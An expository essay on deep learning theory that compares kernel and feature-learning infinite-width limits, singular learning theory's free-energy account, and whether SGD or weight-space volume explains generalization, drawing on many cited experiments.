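Experimenters can move a network between the two regimes without changing its width. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, showed that almost any differentiable model enters the kernel regime, which they call lazy training, if one multiplies its output by a large factor and keeps the starting output near zero. With a squared loss, training is lazy when

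$$\kappa=\|f_0-y\|\,\frac{\|D^2f_0\|}{\|Df_0\|^2}$$

is much smaller than 1. The first factor is the distance from the starting function to the target. The fraction compares how fast the function's gradients change with how large they are, and it shrinks when one scales up the output. For the network with one hidden layer above, wide networks become lazy whenever $s$ goes to infinity, and $s=1$ is the critical case.

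Simon and colleagues reproduced one of these experiments by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate a network of three. At $s=0.1$ the neurons grew and clustered around the three correct directions. At $s=30$ they barely moved, although the loss still fell. A network with kernel scaling reaches $s=30$ at a width of 900.

Laziness hurt performance in the original experiments of Chizat and colleagues. A network with one hidden layer and 100-dimensional inputs did worse on new data as they increased the scale of its starting weights, until it did no better than its linearization. Convolutional networks, a standard type for images, also got worse as they became lazy, until they did no better than some classical linear methods.

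Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared networks with their own kernels instead. They used kernel scaling and the same optimizer settings throughout, so that the network and its kernels would have to agree at infinite width. The main task was to tell dogs from horses in a large synthetic version of CIFAR10. Test error fell roughly as a power of the number of training examples, and the exponents imply quite different returns to more data:

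| Model | Exponent | Fall in error with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel of the finite network at the start | 0.185 | 35% |
| Kernel of the infinite network | 0.213 | 39% |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 51% |

The network kept its advantage across different widths, different optimizers, and the normal range of learning rates. A kernel extracted from a network that had already trained on a fixed number of examples still improved more slowly with data than the network did.

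Vyas and colleagues' most informative result concerns very wide networks. With 4,000 training examples, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it toward that of the infinite-width kernel. Performance declined more on a second task, with 1,000 images of house numbers and widths up to 4,096. So the networks were approaching the kernel limit, as the theorem requires, but at ordinary widths they were far from it and did better for that reason. The researchers claim this only for settings like their two-class image problems.

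Feature-learning limits do better on this test. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) reports that, early in training on fresh data, wide networks with this scaling have the same loss curves and make the same predictions on individual test inputs. On the synthetic CIFAR10 data, this agreement lasted throughout training. On ImageNet and language modeling, differences between widths grew as training went on. Some of the difference came from random starting weights, and averaging several networks removes that part. Averages of narrow networks still did worse than one wide network, so narrowness also causes a systematic error. The limit therefore describes some realistic networks well but becomes less accurate with harder tasks and longer training.

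Practitioners can use such a limit even where it is inexact. They want to tune the learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Yang and Hu trained networks of different widths on CIFAR10 and found that the largest usable learning rate fell as $1/N$ under the standard recipe but stayed constant under μP. The neural tangent recipe also permits a constant learning rate, however, so a stable learning rate alone doesn't favor feature learning. μP has the advantage of keeping training stable while letting the features change at every width.

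The kernel description may still apply to fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network is trained further on a narrower task. Simon and colleagues cite evidence from 2023 and 2025 that fine-tuning of language models is nearly linear in the weights. Fine-tuning could be lazy, by the formula for $\kappa$, because a pretrained model may start close to its new target. But the kernel then comes from features the network learned in pretraining, not from random weights. In the kernel limit of Yang and Hu, pretraining prepares a network for a new task no better than random weights do. Nearly linear fine-tuning is therefore no evidence that pretraining was lazy, and the success of fine-tuning suggests that it was not.

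### When the limit misdescribes every finite network

A theorist who calls a wide network's kernel "constant" might be making an approximation or using an idealization. John Norton's *Approximation and Idealization* (2012) defines an approximation as an inexact description of the system one cares about, and an idealization as a second system, real or imaginary, whose properties serve as inexact descriptions of the first. "This network's kernel is nearly constant" is an approximation, and an infinitely wide network is an idealization.

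Norton separates them because the limit of a property can differ from the property of the limit system. As a sphere of radius 1 is stretched into an ever longer ellipsoid, its shape approaches an infinite cylinder. The cylinder's ratio of surface area to volume is 2, but the ellipsoid's ratio approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36, because the ellipsoid always tapers. The cylinder therefore gives a poor estimate of this ratio, however long the ellipsoid is.

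The same thing can happen with networks. Yang and Hu discuss a toy model from other researchers in which a large learning rate pushes a network out of the kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of its width. Every finite network leaves the regime if trained for long enough, but the infinite network never does, because for any fixed number of steps a wide enough network stays in it. This is consistent with the Dynamical Dichotomy, which holds for a fixed number of steps. Because the growth is logarithmic, increasing the width from 1,000 to a million only doubles the time.

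The amount of training data can cause a similar problem. Vyas and colleagues point out that the equivalence between networks and kernels holds when the width is much larger than the number of training examples. In nearly all real networks, the width is much smaller. Theorists can instead let data and width grow together at a fixed ratio, but the answer may then depend on that ratio. The order of limits also matters within a network. Jacot and colleagues sent the layer widths to infinity one at a time to simplify the proof, and they expected the result to hold when all the widths grow together. Real networks have layers of comparable size, so the second version should describe them.

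Philosophers of physics disagree about how much of an explanation can depend on a limit. A phase transition, such as boiling, involves a sharp break in a thermodynamic quantity, and in the standard theory the break exists only for infinitely many particles. Robert Batterman, in *The Devil in the Details* (2002), argued that limits of this kind are indispensable to some explanations, because the behavior at the limit differs in kind from the behavior before it. Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less is Different* (2011) that large finite systems show the novel behavior in a weaker form. On his view, the limit is a convenient way to describe this finite behavior, which is what real systems have.

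The Dynamical Dichotomy also has a sharp break, between $r=0$ and every $r>0$. Yang and Hu's conditions permit a recipe with $r=0.1$, which belongs to the kernel class. Ignoring constants, its features move by $N^{-0.1}$ of their mean-field amount, which is about 0.5 at a width of 1,000 and 0.25 at a width of a million, and falls below 1% only beyond a width of $10^{20}$. The features stay fixed in this recipe's limit, but they would change in any network that anyone could build. Butterfield's view fits this case better. The limit explains why there are two classes, but to make a claim about a real network, we also need to know how quickly networks approach the limit as width grows.

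One network can also belong to many sequences. A network of width 900 with kernel scaling is the same function as a mean-field network with an output factor of 30, and nothing about the network determines how a theorist should widen it. Depth provides a realistic example. In a residual network, each of $L$ layers adds its output to a running total, which stays finite as $L$ grows if each contribution is multiplied by $1/L$ or $1/\sqrt L$. Random contributions of ordinary size add up to about $\sqrt L$, so with the factor $1/\sqrt L$ they still affect the total, which diffuses from layer to layer like a particle in a fluid, whereas with $1/L$ they cancel out and the total changes smoothly.

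The two limits also differ in how layers learn, by an argument like the one for width. If training changes the final total by about 1 and the $L$ layers contribute equally to that change, each contribution changes by about $1/L$. The layer's own output then changes by about 1 if the factor is $1/L$, but by only about $1/\sqrt L$ if the factor is $1/\sqrt L$. In the second case, each layer becomes nearly linear in its weights as depth grows. Simon and colleagues cite 2025 work by Dey and others in which transformers, the architecture behind language models, converge to qualitatively different solutions in the two limits. They say it isn't yet clear which limit is more important. A 48-layer transformer belongs to sequences of both kinds, so calling it "approximately infinitely deep" doesn't describe its behavior unless the limit is specified.

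Despite these difficulties, many theorists share what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis, that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones. If so, finite size should save money but usually worsen performance. A general benefit of finite size that nobody could get in another way would refute the hypothesis. Vyas and colleagues' experiments did not find such a benefit. Some of their networks got worse with width, but those networks had kernel scaling, and the narrower ones did better because they learned features, which networks can also do in a different infinite limit.

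### Kernels that adapt to the data

Feature learning rules out a fixed kernel, but it doesn't rule out a description by kernels. Consider a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no additive constants, so that doubling every weight multiplies the output by four. Train it with a squared loss and weight decay, a penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ on large weights. If training reaches a point where the gradient is zero, then

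$$\beta\theta=\sum_i\bigl(y_i-f(x_i)\bigr)\nabla_\theta f(x_i).$$

For this network, $\theta^\top\nabla_\theta f(x)=2f(x)$. Multiplying both sides by $\nabla_\theta f(x)$ and solving for the errors gives

$$f(x)=k(x)^\top\,(K+2\beta I)^{-1}\,y,$$

where $K$ contains the neural tangent kernel between training examples at the end of training, and $k(x)$ contains the kernel between $x$ and each of them. This is ordinary kernel regression with a penalty. It holds at any width, however far the features have moved.

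*Adaptive Kernel Predictors from Feature-Learning Infinite Limits of Neural Networks* (Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) derives equations for the adapted kernels of infinitely wide networks, both Bayesian networks and those trained by gradient flow with weight decay. On benchmark datasets, these kernels had lower test loss than the fixed kernels of the lazy regime.

*From Kernels to Features* (Rubin et al., 2025) compares the view that training only rescales a network's kernel with the view that it also changes the kernel's direction, making it more sensitive to some patterns than others. Rubin and colleagues found that a rescaled kernel is enough to predict the average output of a linear network, even though directional changes also occur. For nonlinear networks, rescaling isn't enough. Two descriptions can therefore give the same average predictions for a network while differing about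 what happened inside it.

"This network is a kernel machine" and "this network learns features" can both be true. They conflict only over whether the kernel $K$ is fixed before training. If it is, a theorist can predict test error without working out what the network learns, whereas deriving an adaptive kernel requires a theory of feature learning. A small value of $y^\top K^{-1}y$, where $y$ is the vector of labels, also means different things in the two cases. With a fixed kernel, it shows that the labels suit the network's initial biases, but if $K$ has adapted to $y$, it may only show that training fitted the kernel to the labels.

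## Bayesian posteriors and gradient descent

Both infinite-width limits describe training as motion away from a starting point. Singular learning theory (SLT) instead describes the Bayesian posterior for a network of fixed size as the amount of data grows, without reference to a starting point. Whether SLT competes with theories of gradient descent depends on how closely trained networks follow that posterior.

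### From volume to free energy

A statistical model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change in the weights changes the predictions at first order. Otherwise it is singular. For the toy network $abx$ with a true function of zero, take the excess loss to be $a^2b^2$. Among weights between $-1$ and $1$, the area with excess loss below $\epsilon$ is

$$4\sqrt{\epsilon}\,\Bigl(1+\tfrac12\log\tfrac1\epsilon\Bigr).$$

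For $\epsilon=0.0001$ this is about 0.22, whereas the bowl $a^2+b^2$ has an area of only 0.0003. Watanabe's general law, with its logarithmic factor written out, is

$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\Bigl(\log\tfrac1\epsilon\Bigr)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient and $m$ is a whole number called the multiplicity. Here $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. If the true function is $6x$ instead, the perfect weights form the smooth curve $ab=6$, and then $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$. The crossing point in the first case affects only $m$.

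*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) restates the general recipe. A theorem from algebraic geometry gives new coordinates in which the excess loss is a product of powers $u_1^{2k_1}\cdots u_d^{2k_d}$ and the change of volume is proportional to $u_1^{h_1}\cdots u_d^{h_d}$. Then $\lambda$ is the smallest value of $(h_j+1)/2k_j$, and $m$ is the number of coordinates that attain it. Finding these coordinates is so hard that mathematicians have exact values for only a few kinds of network.

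The volume law leads to the marginal likelihood, $Z_n=\int e^{-nL_n(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, where $L_n$ is the average training loss on $n$ examples and $\varphi$ is the prior. The exponential suppresses weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than $1/n$, so the integral is roughly $e^{-nL_n(w_0)}\,V(1/n)$, where $w_0$ is an optimal setting of the weights. Its negative logarithm is the free energy:

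$$F_n = nL_n(w_0)+\lambda\log n-(m-1)\log\log n+O(1).$$

The last term stays bounded as $n$ grows and includes the effect of the prior. The proof assumes that the loss is an analytic function of the weights and that the log-likelihood meets a further condition. This condition holds if the network can represent the true function, but Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

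A region of weight space with low free energy has high posterior probability, so the formula describes a tradeoff between fit and complexity. Suppose one region's loss is 0.01 higher than another's, but its $\lambda$ is smaller by 10. The simpler region has the higher posterior probability as long as $0.01n<10\log n$, which holds up to about 9,100 examples. Beyond that, the posterior shifts to the lower-loss region. In SLT, such a shift is called a phase transition.

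The same formula gives the generalization error. The free energy is the total loss a Bayesian incurs by predicting the examples one at a time, so the expected loss on the next example is the expected increase from $F_n$ to $F_{n+1}$. As *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020) explains, subtracting the lowest achievable loss leaves $\lambda\log(n+1)-\lambda\log n$, or about $\lambda/n$. This is the error when predictions are averaged over the whole posterior, which a single trained network does not do. In singular models, a single best-fitting set of weights generalizes worse than this average, according to work cited in *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025).

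### How strongly the posterior favors sparse solutions

The four-weight model with $w_i=u_i^2-v_i^2$ is small enough to check all this by hand. Suppose first that the inputs have full rank, meaning they vary in both directions, so enough data will determine both coefficients. The excess loss then behaves like $(w_1-w_1^*)^2+(w_2-w_2^*)^2$, where $w_i^*$ are the true coefficients, and each term depends only on its own pair of weights, $u_i$ and $v_i$.

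If $w_i^*$ is not zero, the solutions of $u_i^2-v_i^2=w_i^*$ form smooth curves, and the pair $(u_i,v_i)$ contributes $\lambda=1/2$ with $m=1$. If $w_i^*=0$, the left side factors into $(u_i-v_i)(u_i+v_i)$, so the solutions form the same cross as $ab=0$, with $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=2$. The values of $\lambda$ add across separate pairs, as do the values of $m-1$, so the target $(0,1)$ has $\lambda=1$ and $m=2$, and the target $(0.4,0.8)$ has $\lambda=1$ and $m=1$.

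The leading terms give the sparse target a free-energy advantage of only $\log\log n$, which is about 1.9 at $n=1{,}000$ and 2.6 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. With full-rank inputs, only one of the two solutions fits the data, so this advantage does not represent a choice between them.

The choice arises when every input is a multiple of $(1,2)$, as in the earlier example with a single training point. Every weight setting with $w_1+2w_2=2$ fits the data perfectly. These settings form a smooth surface, so $\lambda=1/2$ and $m=1$ everywhere on it, including at weights that compute $(0,1)$ and $(0.4,0.8)$. The leading terms are therefore equal for all these solutions, but gradient flow started from $\alpha=0.01$ ends almost exactly at the sparse one, $(0,1)$.

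The prior can give a Bayesian a strong preference for sparsity, but that preference appears in the term that SLT treats as constant. The earlier full-rank case with 1,000 examples shows this, assuming uncorrelated inputs, noise of unit variance, and a sample whose best fit equals the truth. With independent Gaussian priors of standard deviation 1 on the four weights, the sparse target's actual advantage is about 0.8, less than half of $\log\log n$. With a standard deviation of 0.1, it is about 9.5, because the narrower prior heavily penalizes $\sum_i(u_i^2+v_i^2)$, which is lower for the sparse target, as before. So Murfet's guess that the prior could account for the effects of starting scale works in this model, but only because a "lower-order" term is the largest one.

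### The dispute over the leading terms

In 2026, commenters on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* argued about whether this is typical of real networks. One objected that SLT takes the number of examples, $n$, to infinity, which is the opposite of overparameterization. They guessed that Bayesian networks usually generalize correctly at a smaller $n$ than the $n$ at which SLT's leading terms dominate. They believed this strongly for infinitely wide networks and reasonably strongly for mildly overparameterized ones. They also doubted that the weights computing a given function are well described as a small region around one point.

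A defender of SLT replied that calling it a theory of an infinite limit is misleading, because most of its mathematics concerns the difference between the training loss on a finite sample and the average loss over all possible samples. The defender said that physicists and statisticians routinely use asymptotic expansions at finite values, and that only experiments can show where an expansion is accurate. The defender also cited examples in Watanabe's textbooks where the predicted behavior appears without enormous datasets. The critic agreed that their own argument wasn't conclusive, but said that theorists can also estimate the neglected terms or work out special cases.

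A linear model is one such case. Give it $N$ uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, noise of unit variance, a true function of zero, and a prior variance of $1/N$ for each weight, which is the usual scaling in wide networks. Its $\lambda$ is $N/2$. The average of $F_n-nL_n(w_0)$ is at most

$$\frac N2\log\Bigl(1+\frac nN\Bigr).$$

With $N=10$ and $n=1{,}000$, the bound is 23 and $\lambda\log n$ is 35, so the leading term gives a reasonable idea of the bound's size. With $N=10{,}000$ and the same data, the bound is 477, but $\lambda\log n$ is about 34,500. The supposedly constant term contains $-\frac N2\log N$, which cancels most of the leading term.

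This supports the critic about heavily overparameterized models, but not decisively, because the linear model is regular, and a comparison between two functions depends only on the difference between their free energies, where large shared terms cancel. It does show that the formula needs $n$ to be large compared with a quantity that grows with the network. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) also calls the original theory "inherently asymptotic" and develops a version for finite samples.

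### From posteriors to trajectories

Even a perfect account of the posterior would not explain gradient descent. In his interview with Filan, Murfet said the missing link was a comparison between the average test error of many networks trained with SGD and the average error of weights drawn from the posterior. If the endpoints of training were distributed roughly like the posterior, SLT's results would carry over to trained networks. He did not expect anyone to show this soon. He thought the comparison most plausible when training could end at either of two nearby solutions, one simpler and one more accurate. If the solutions are far apart, the outcome depends on the whole training path.

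Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds Gaussian noise to every gradient step, and in the limit of small steps and long runs its weights follow a posterior distribution. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) derives a version in which the prior variance is the temperature of the noise divided by the strength of the weight decay. This distribution does not depend on the starting weights, so in the four-weight model a long enough SGLD run would give the same distribution for any value of $\alpha$, whereas the result of gradient flow depends on $\alpha$.

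Reducing the noise to zero doesn't remove the difference. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) points out that the order of limits matters. With no noise, the network stays wherever gradient flow stops, but with any positive amount of noise it eventually explores the other solutions too, though this may take a very long time. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) describes the time SGLD needs as unrealistic and says that ordinary training probably does not sample the posterior.

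Ordinary SGD is already noisy because it chooses batches at random. In 2017, Stephan Mandt, Matthew Hoffman and David Blei treated SGD with a constant learning rate as approximately sampling from the posterior. They assumed that the loss is bowl-shaped near the minimum, an assumption that SLT rejects. In a direction with curvature $h$ and gradient noise of variance $C$, the weights eventually fluctuate with variance proportional to $C/h$, while the posterior's variance is proportional to $1/h$. The two match, up to an overall temperature, if $C$ is the same in every direction. If $C$ is proportional to $h$, the weights spread equally in all directions and don't match the posterior.

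Later work suggests that the noise in SGD is less like thermal noise. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes it as extremely uneven across directions and often heavy-tailed, with rare large jumps. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) derives that SGD tends toward the minima where gradients fluctuate least between batches. In its experiments, more uneven label noise led to sharper solutions. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) still relates SGD to the Bayesian posterior, but adds a correction for accessibility because SGD cannot reasonably reach some regions that have posterior weight.

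*Math for AI safety* (2026) is more optimistic and cites Khan and Rue's derivation of SGD as an approximation to a Bayesian update rule. But that derivation restricts the posterior to a Gaussian of fixed shape, which discards the volume information that $\lambda$ measures.

*Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (Larsson, 2026) provides the closest connection to SLT's geometry. Larsson studied gradient descent with equal noise in all directions, starting from zero-loss weights, as the noise becomes small relative to the gradient. His candidate for the limiting motion drifts toward points with smaller $\lambda$ or, where $\lambda$ is equal, larger $m$. On the loss $x_1^2x_2^2$, the motion runs along one axis until it reaches the origin and stays there. A difference in $m$, which changes the free energy only at order $\log\log n$, can thus determine where this motion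 ends. Larsson has not proved that the noisy process converges to this motion, and the result doesn't cover SGD's uneven noise or networks with ReLU activations.

### Learning in stages

Deep linear networks are Murfet's main example of the two accounts agreeing. Consider a network with two layers, $f(x)=W_2W_1x$, that learns to imitate a fixed matrix from uncorrelated inputs. The target matrix breaks up into independent patterns, each with a strength $s$. If the weights start small, balanced between the layers and aligned with these patterns, the learned strength $p$ of each pattern obeys

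$$\frac{dp}{dt}=2p\,(s-p).$$

At first, $p$ grows exponentially at a rate of $2s$, so strong patterns appear much earlier than weak ones. Starting from $p=10^{-6}$, a pattern with $s=4$ reaches half its strength at time 1.9, and one with $s=1$ does so at time 6.9. For most of the time between these two points, the network computes a nearly rank-one matrix and the loss hardly changes. The weights are then near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still decreases in some directions. Researchers call this behavior saddle-to-saddle learning.

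A Bayesian posterior also moves from simple to complex solutions in such networks, and in a similar order, but it moves because $n$ grows. Gradient descent passes through the ranks on a fixed dataset, for which the posterior may already favor the full-rank solution. The stages of gradient descent also depend on small starting weights. If both patterns start at $p=0.5$, there is no plateau, although the posterior is the same. Batch noise may reduce this dependence. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites research in which a continuous-time model of SGD depended less on initialization than gradient flow did, and had an additional bias toward simple solutions.

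The evidence is thinner for nonlinear networks. Murfet reported that SGD seemed to favor solutions with higher posterior probability in a small model his group had studied. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) still describes the connection between SLT and stage-wise SGD training as conjectural.

### Measuring λ at trained weights

Researchers can estimate $\lambda$ around one trained network without knowing the whole posterior. Near the trained weights $w^*$, the volume at excess loss $\epsilon$ is proportional to $\epsilon^{\lambda-1}$, if $m=1$. A tempered posterior, which multiplies the log-likelihood by a factor $\beta$, weights this volume by $e^{-n\beta\epsilon}$. The mean excess loss is then $\lambda/n\beta$, which gives the estimator

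$$\hat\lambda=n\beta\,\bigl(\mathbb E_\beta[L_n(w)]-L_n(w^*)\bigr),\qquad \beta=\frac1{\log n}.$$

The choice of $\beta$ comes from Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). In practice, an SGLD run starts at $w^*$, a penalty on distance from $w^*$ keeps it nearby, and the experimenter averages the loss over the run.

Lau and colleagues tested this on deep linear networks, whose exact coefficients Miki Aoyagi had calculated, and got accurate estimates for networks with up to 100 million weights. They have not proved that the distance penalty leaves $\lambda$ unchanged. Worse, existing convergence theorems for SGLD exclude these networks, because their gradients grow too fast far from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, found that plain SGLD could be accurate at some step sizes, but a significant fraction of runs at those step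 sizes diverged. Plain SGLD also consistently underestimated $\lambda$ at the most degenerate solutions. A variant that rescales the gradients was more stable and ranked networks more accurately. In a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate values with no warning sign. Murfet trusts changes in $\hat\lambda$ during training more than its absolute values, which he thinks are probably wrong for language models.

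He also argued that $\hat\lambda$ is meaningful even if SGD never samples the posterior. It measures how much the loss rises when one perturbs the trained weights, which is a property of the network regardless of how it was trained. In a transformer with three million weights, his group used it to help identify four or five stages of training that were mostly invisible in the loss curve. Lau and colleagues trained ResNet18, an image classifier, on CIFAR10 and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all gave lower $\hat\lambda$ and higher test accuracy, even when the training loss was close to zero.

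The ResNet result supports $\lambda$ as a measurement, but it counts against the simplest Bayesian story. A posterior depends on the data, the network and the prior, so batch size should make no difference if SGD draws samples from it. One could reply that batch size changes the temperature of a tempered posterior. The test error then depends on more than $\lambda$, though. At inverse temperature $\beta$, the formula in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) replaces $\lambda/n$ with

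$$\frac1n\left(\frac{\lambda-\nu(\beta)}{\beta}+\nu(\beta)\right),$$

where $\nu$, the singular fluctuation, measures how much the log-likelihood of individual examples varies across the posterior.

An estimate of $\lambda$ is compatible with any account of how training reached the weights. The claim that training reached them because $\lambda$ is low can conflict with theories of implicit bias. It also cannot explain why training reaches one perfect fit rather than another in the four-weight model with one training example, because $\lambda$ is the same at every perfect fit.

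## Whether the optimizer or the weight space selects the solution

Researchers have proposed two explanations of why training a real network ends at a perfect fit that generalizes rather than at one that doesn't. One is that the optimizer, gradient descent, moves toward the perfect fits that generalize. The other is that most points in weight space that fit the data compute functions that generalize, so almost any method of finding a fit will do. Both explanations address the same question about the same networks, and an experimenter can compare them by replacing gradient descent with random guessing of the weights.

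### What gradient descent selects

The best-known theorems about the optimizer in classification concern margins. Take a linear classifier that labels an input $x$ as $+1$ or $-1$ according to the sign of $w^\top x$. If it gets every training example right, its margin is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest example:

$$\min_i \frac{y_i\,w^\top x_i}{\|w\|}.$$

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), Daniel Soudry and colleagues proved that when gradient descent trains a linear model, the direction of the weight vector $w$ converges to the one with the largest margin, whatever the starting weights. They assumed data that some linear classifier fits perfectly, small enough steps, and a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-y w^\top x})$. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, making $w$ longer always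 lowers this loss, so $w$ grows without bound. Each example's contribution to the gradient is scaled by about $e^{-y_i w^\top x_i}$, so as $w$ grows, the examples nearest the boundary contribute most of the gradient. The error in the direction shrinks only like $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving it requires squaring the number of steps.

Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li extended this to some nonlinear networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020). A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$, as in a ReLU network without bias terms. Lyu and Li also assumed a logistic or exponential loss, very small steps, and a training loss already low enough that the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the margin never decreases, and any direction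 that the weights converge to satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin. That direction need not have the largest margin, or even a locally largest one.

Neither theorem guarantees good generalization. Suppose a linear classifier in the plane has two training examples, both labeled $+1$, at angles of 0° and 60° and at the same distance from the origin. Every weight vector $w$ at an angle between −30° and 90° fits them. Gradient descent converges to 30°, whereas a random fit is equally likely to be at any angle in that range. If the correct classifier is at 30° and test inputs come from all directions equally, gradient descent makes no errors and a random fit has an average error of 17%. If the second example is instead three times as far from the origin, the same weight vectors fit, but gradient descent converges to 0°, which now has the largest margin. If the correct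 classifier is then at 60°, gradient descent has an error of 33% and a random fit averages 21%.

### Three claims about volume

Weight space is infinite, so the "volume" of a region usually means its probability under some chosen distribution, such as the one that supplies the starting weights. (The learning coefficient λ describes how fast such a volume shrinks with the loss tolerance.) People who discuss the volume hypothesis make or deny at least three claims:

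- **Volume suffices.** Weights drawn at random from those that fit the training data usually generalize well.
- **Training samples by volume.** The probability that training ends at a function is proportional to the volume of the fitting weights that compute it.
- **The optimizer helps.** Trained networks have lower test error, on average, than random draws that fit the same data.

If training samples by volume, the optimizer can't improve generalization, because training and random sampling then produce the same functions with the same probabilities. If training doesn't sample by volume, the optimizer could help, or it could make generalization worse, as it does in the second version of the linear example. Volume can suffice even when the optimizer helps. For example, random fits might have 90% accuracy and trained networks 95%. The two claims conflict only if "generalize well" means "generalize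 as well as trained networks do". Sampling by volume also doesn't imply that volume suffices, because training would generalize badly if most of the volume did.

### Replacing gradient descent with random draws

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training finds functions in proportion to the volume of weight space that produces them. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 neurons to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 MNIST images. They repeated the training a million times from different random weights and stopped each run after the first pass through the data that ended with no training errors. They identified the resulting functions by their labels on 100 test images, which allows for $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$, different functions.

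Drawing random weights until a network fits 10,000 labels is infeasible, so the researchers approximated it with the Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network. The Gaussian process had an average test error of 1.61%, against 1.88% for SGD. The 913 functions found by both procedures accounted for 99.96% of the Gaussian process's probability and 97.70% of SGD's. The two probabilities for a function were typically within a factor of ten of each other, which is close agreement given that the average function had a probability of about $10^{-30}$.

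It is not exact, though. With a logistic-type loss and a variant of SGD called Adam, the average error rose from 1.13% to 2.67% as the batch size went from 32 to 512, even though batch size has no effect on volume. Mingard and colleagues call such effects second-order. They use volume to explain why overparameterized networks generalize at all, which they treat as a separate question from how tuning improves them. Both error rates are small compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but explaining why one network makes less than half as many errors as another requires the optimizer.

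Similar average errors are also weak evidence that two procedures select the same functions. The researchers' calculation with the neural tangent kernel had an average error of 1.69%, yet in ten million samples it never produced functions that together accounted for about a third of SGD's probability. The procedures differed more when the researchers randomized 20% of the training labels. Trained networks then averaged 13.4% error and the Gaussian process 5.80%. In this case, training did not sample functions in proportion to their volume in weight space, and the optimizer increased the error.

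In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew the weights of finite networks at random, a procedure they called Guess and Check. They drew each of the more than 10,000 weights in LeNet, a small image network, uniformly between −1 and 1, and kept the networks that classified every training image correctly. They used two classes and between 2 and 32 training images. The experiment had to be small because the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the number of training images. Coin-flip guesses fit 16 binary labels once in 65,536 attempts on average, but 32 labels only once in 4.3 billion.

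Chiang and colleagues reported that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained with SGD. But this depended on comparing networks with similar training losses, after normalizing the size of the weights. In their slides *Loss landscape is all you need*, they acknowledged that SGD would do much better without this matching, because most of the randomly sampled networks have higher losses. The matching is hard to justify if the question is whether the optimizer matters, since reaching a lower loss (and so a larger margin) may be one of the optimizer's effects.

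A further problem, reported by Peleg and Hein (2024) in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, is that starting weights between −1 and 1 give this network very large outputs. The loss and its gradient therefore become tiny as soon as the classifications are right, and SGD effectively stops. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, and drew 2,000 more at random. With the original starting weights, SGD averaged 83.6% test accuracy and random drawing 82.8%. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of random drawing didn't change, because rescaling a layer of this ReLU network leaves its classifications the same.

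Random drawing was far more accurate than guessing, which gets 50%, and SGD made less than a quarter as many errors as random drawing. In this experiment, volume suffices in the weak sense, but the optimizer also helps, so training did not sample solutions in proportion to their volume. Peleg and Hein attribute much of the optimizer's benefit to larger margins, as one would expect from the theorems.

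This probably doesn't fully explain Mingard and colleagues' result. They also stopped training as soon as the network fitted the data, but they got similar agreement when they continued for 64 passes after reaching zero training error. However, their cleanest comparisons used a squared loss, which the margin theorems exclude because it penalizes outputs that overshoot the label.

### Width and depth

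*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) compares the two procedures by proof. The learner must reconstruct a low-rank matrix $W^*$ from $n$ measurements, each a weighted sum of the matrix's entries. It represents its guess as a product of weight matrices, $W=W_d\cdots W_2W_1$, optionally with a nonlinear activation function between layers. The depth $d$ is the number of weight matrices, and the width $k$ is the size of the inner ones. The generalization loss measures error in the directions that the measurements don't cover.

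One theorem shows that random drawing gets worse with width when the activation function is antisymmetric, meaning $\sigma(-z)=-\sigma(z)$, as for tanh or no activation at all. As the width $k$ grows, the chance that a random draw with training loss below a fixed threshold also generalizes well approaches the chance for a draw that ignores the data. With Gaussian weights, the difference is at most of order $1/\sqrt k$. This happens because each entry of $W$ is a sum over many paths through the network, and in the limit the entries become independent Gaussians, so fitting the measured directions gives no information about the others. An earlier theorem shows that gradient descent from very small weights generalizes for two-layer networks with no activation function, when the measurements nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices. In this case the optimizer provably helps, and volume in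 weight space does not suffice at large width.

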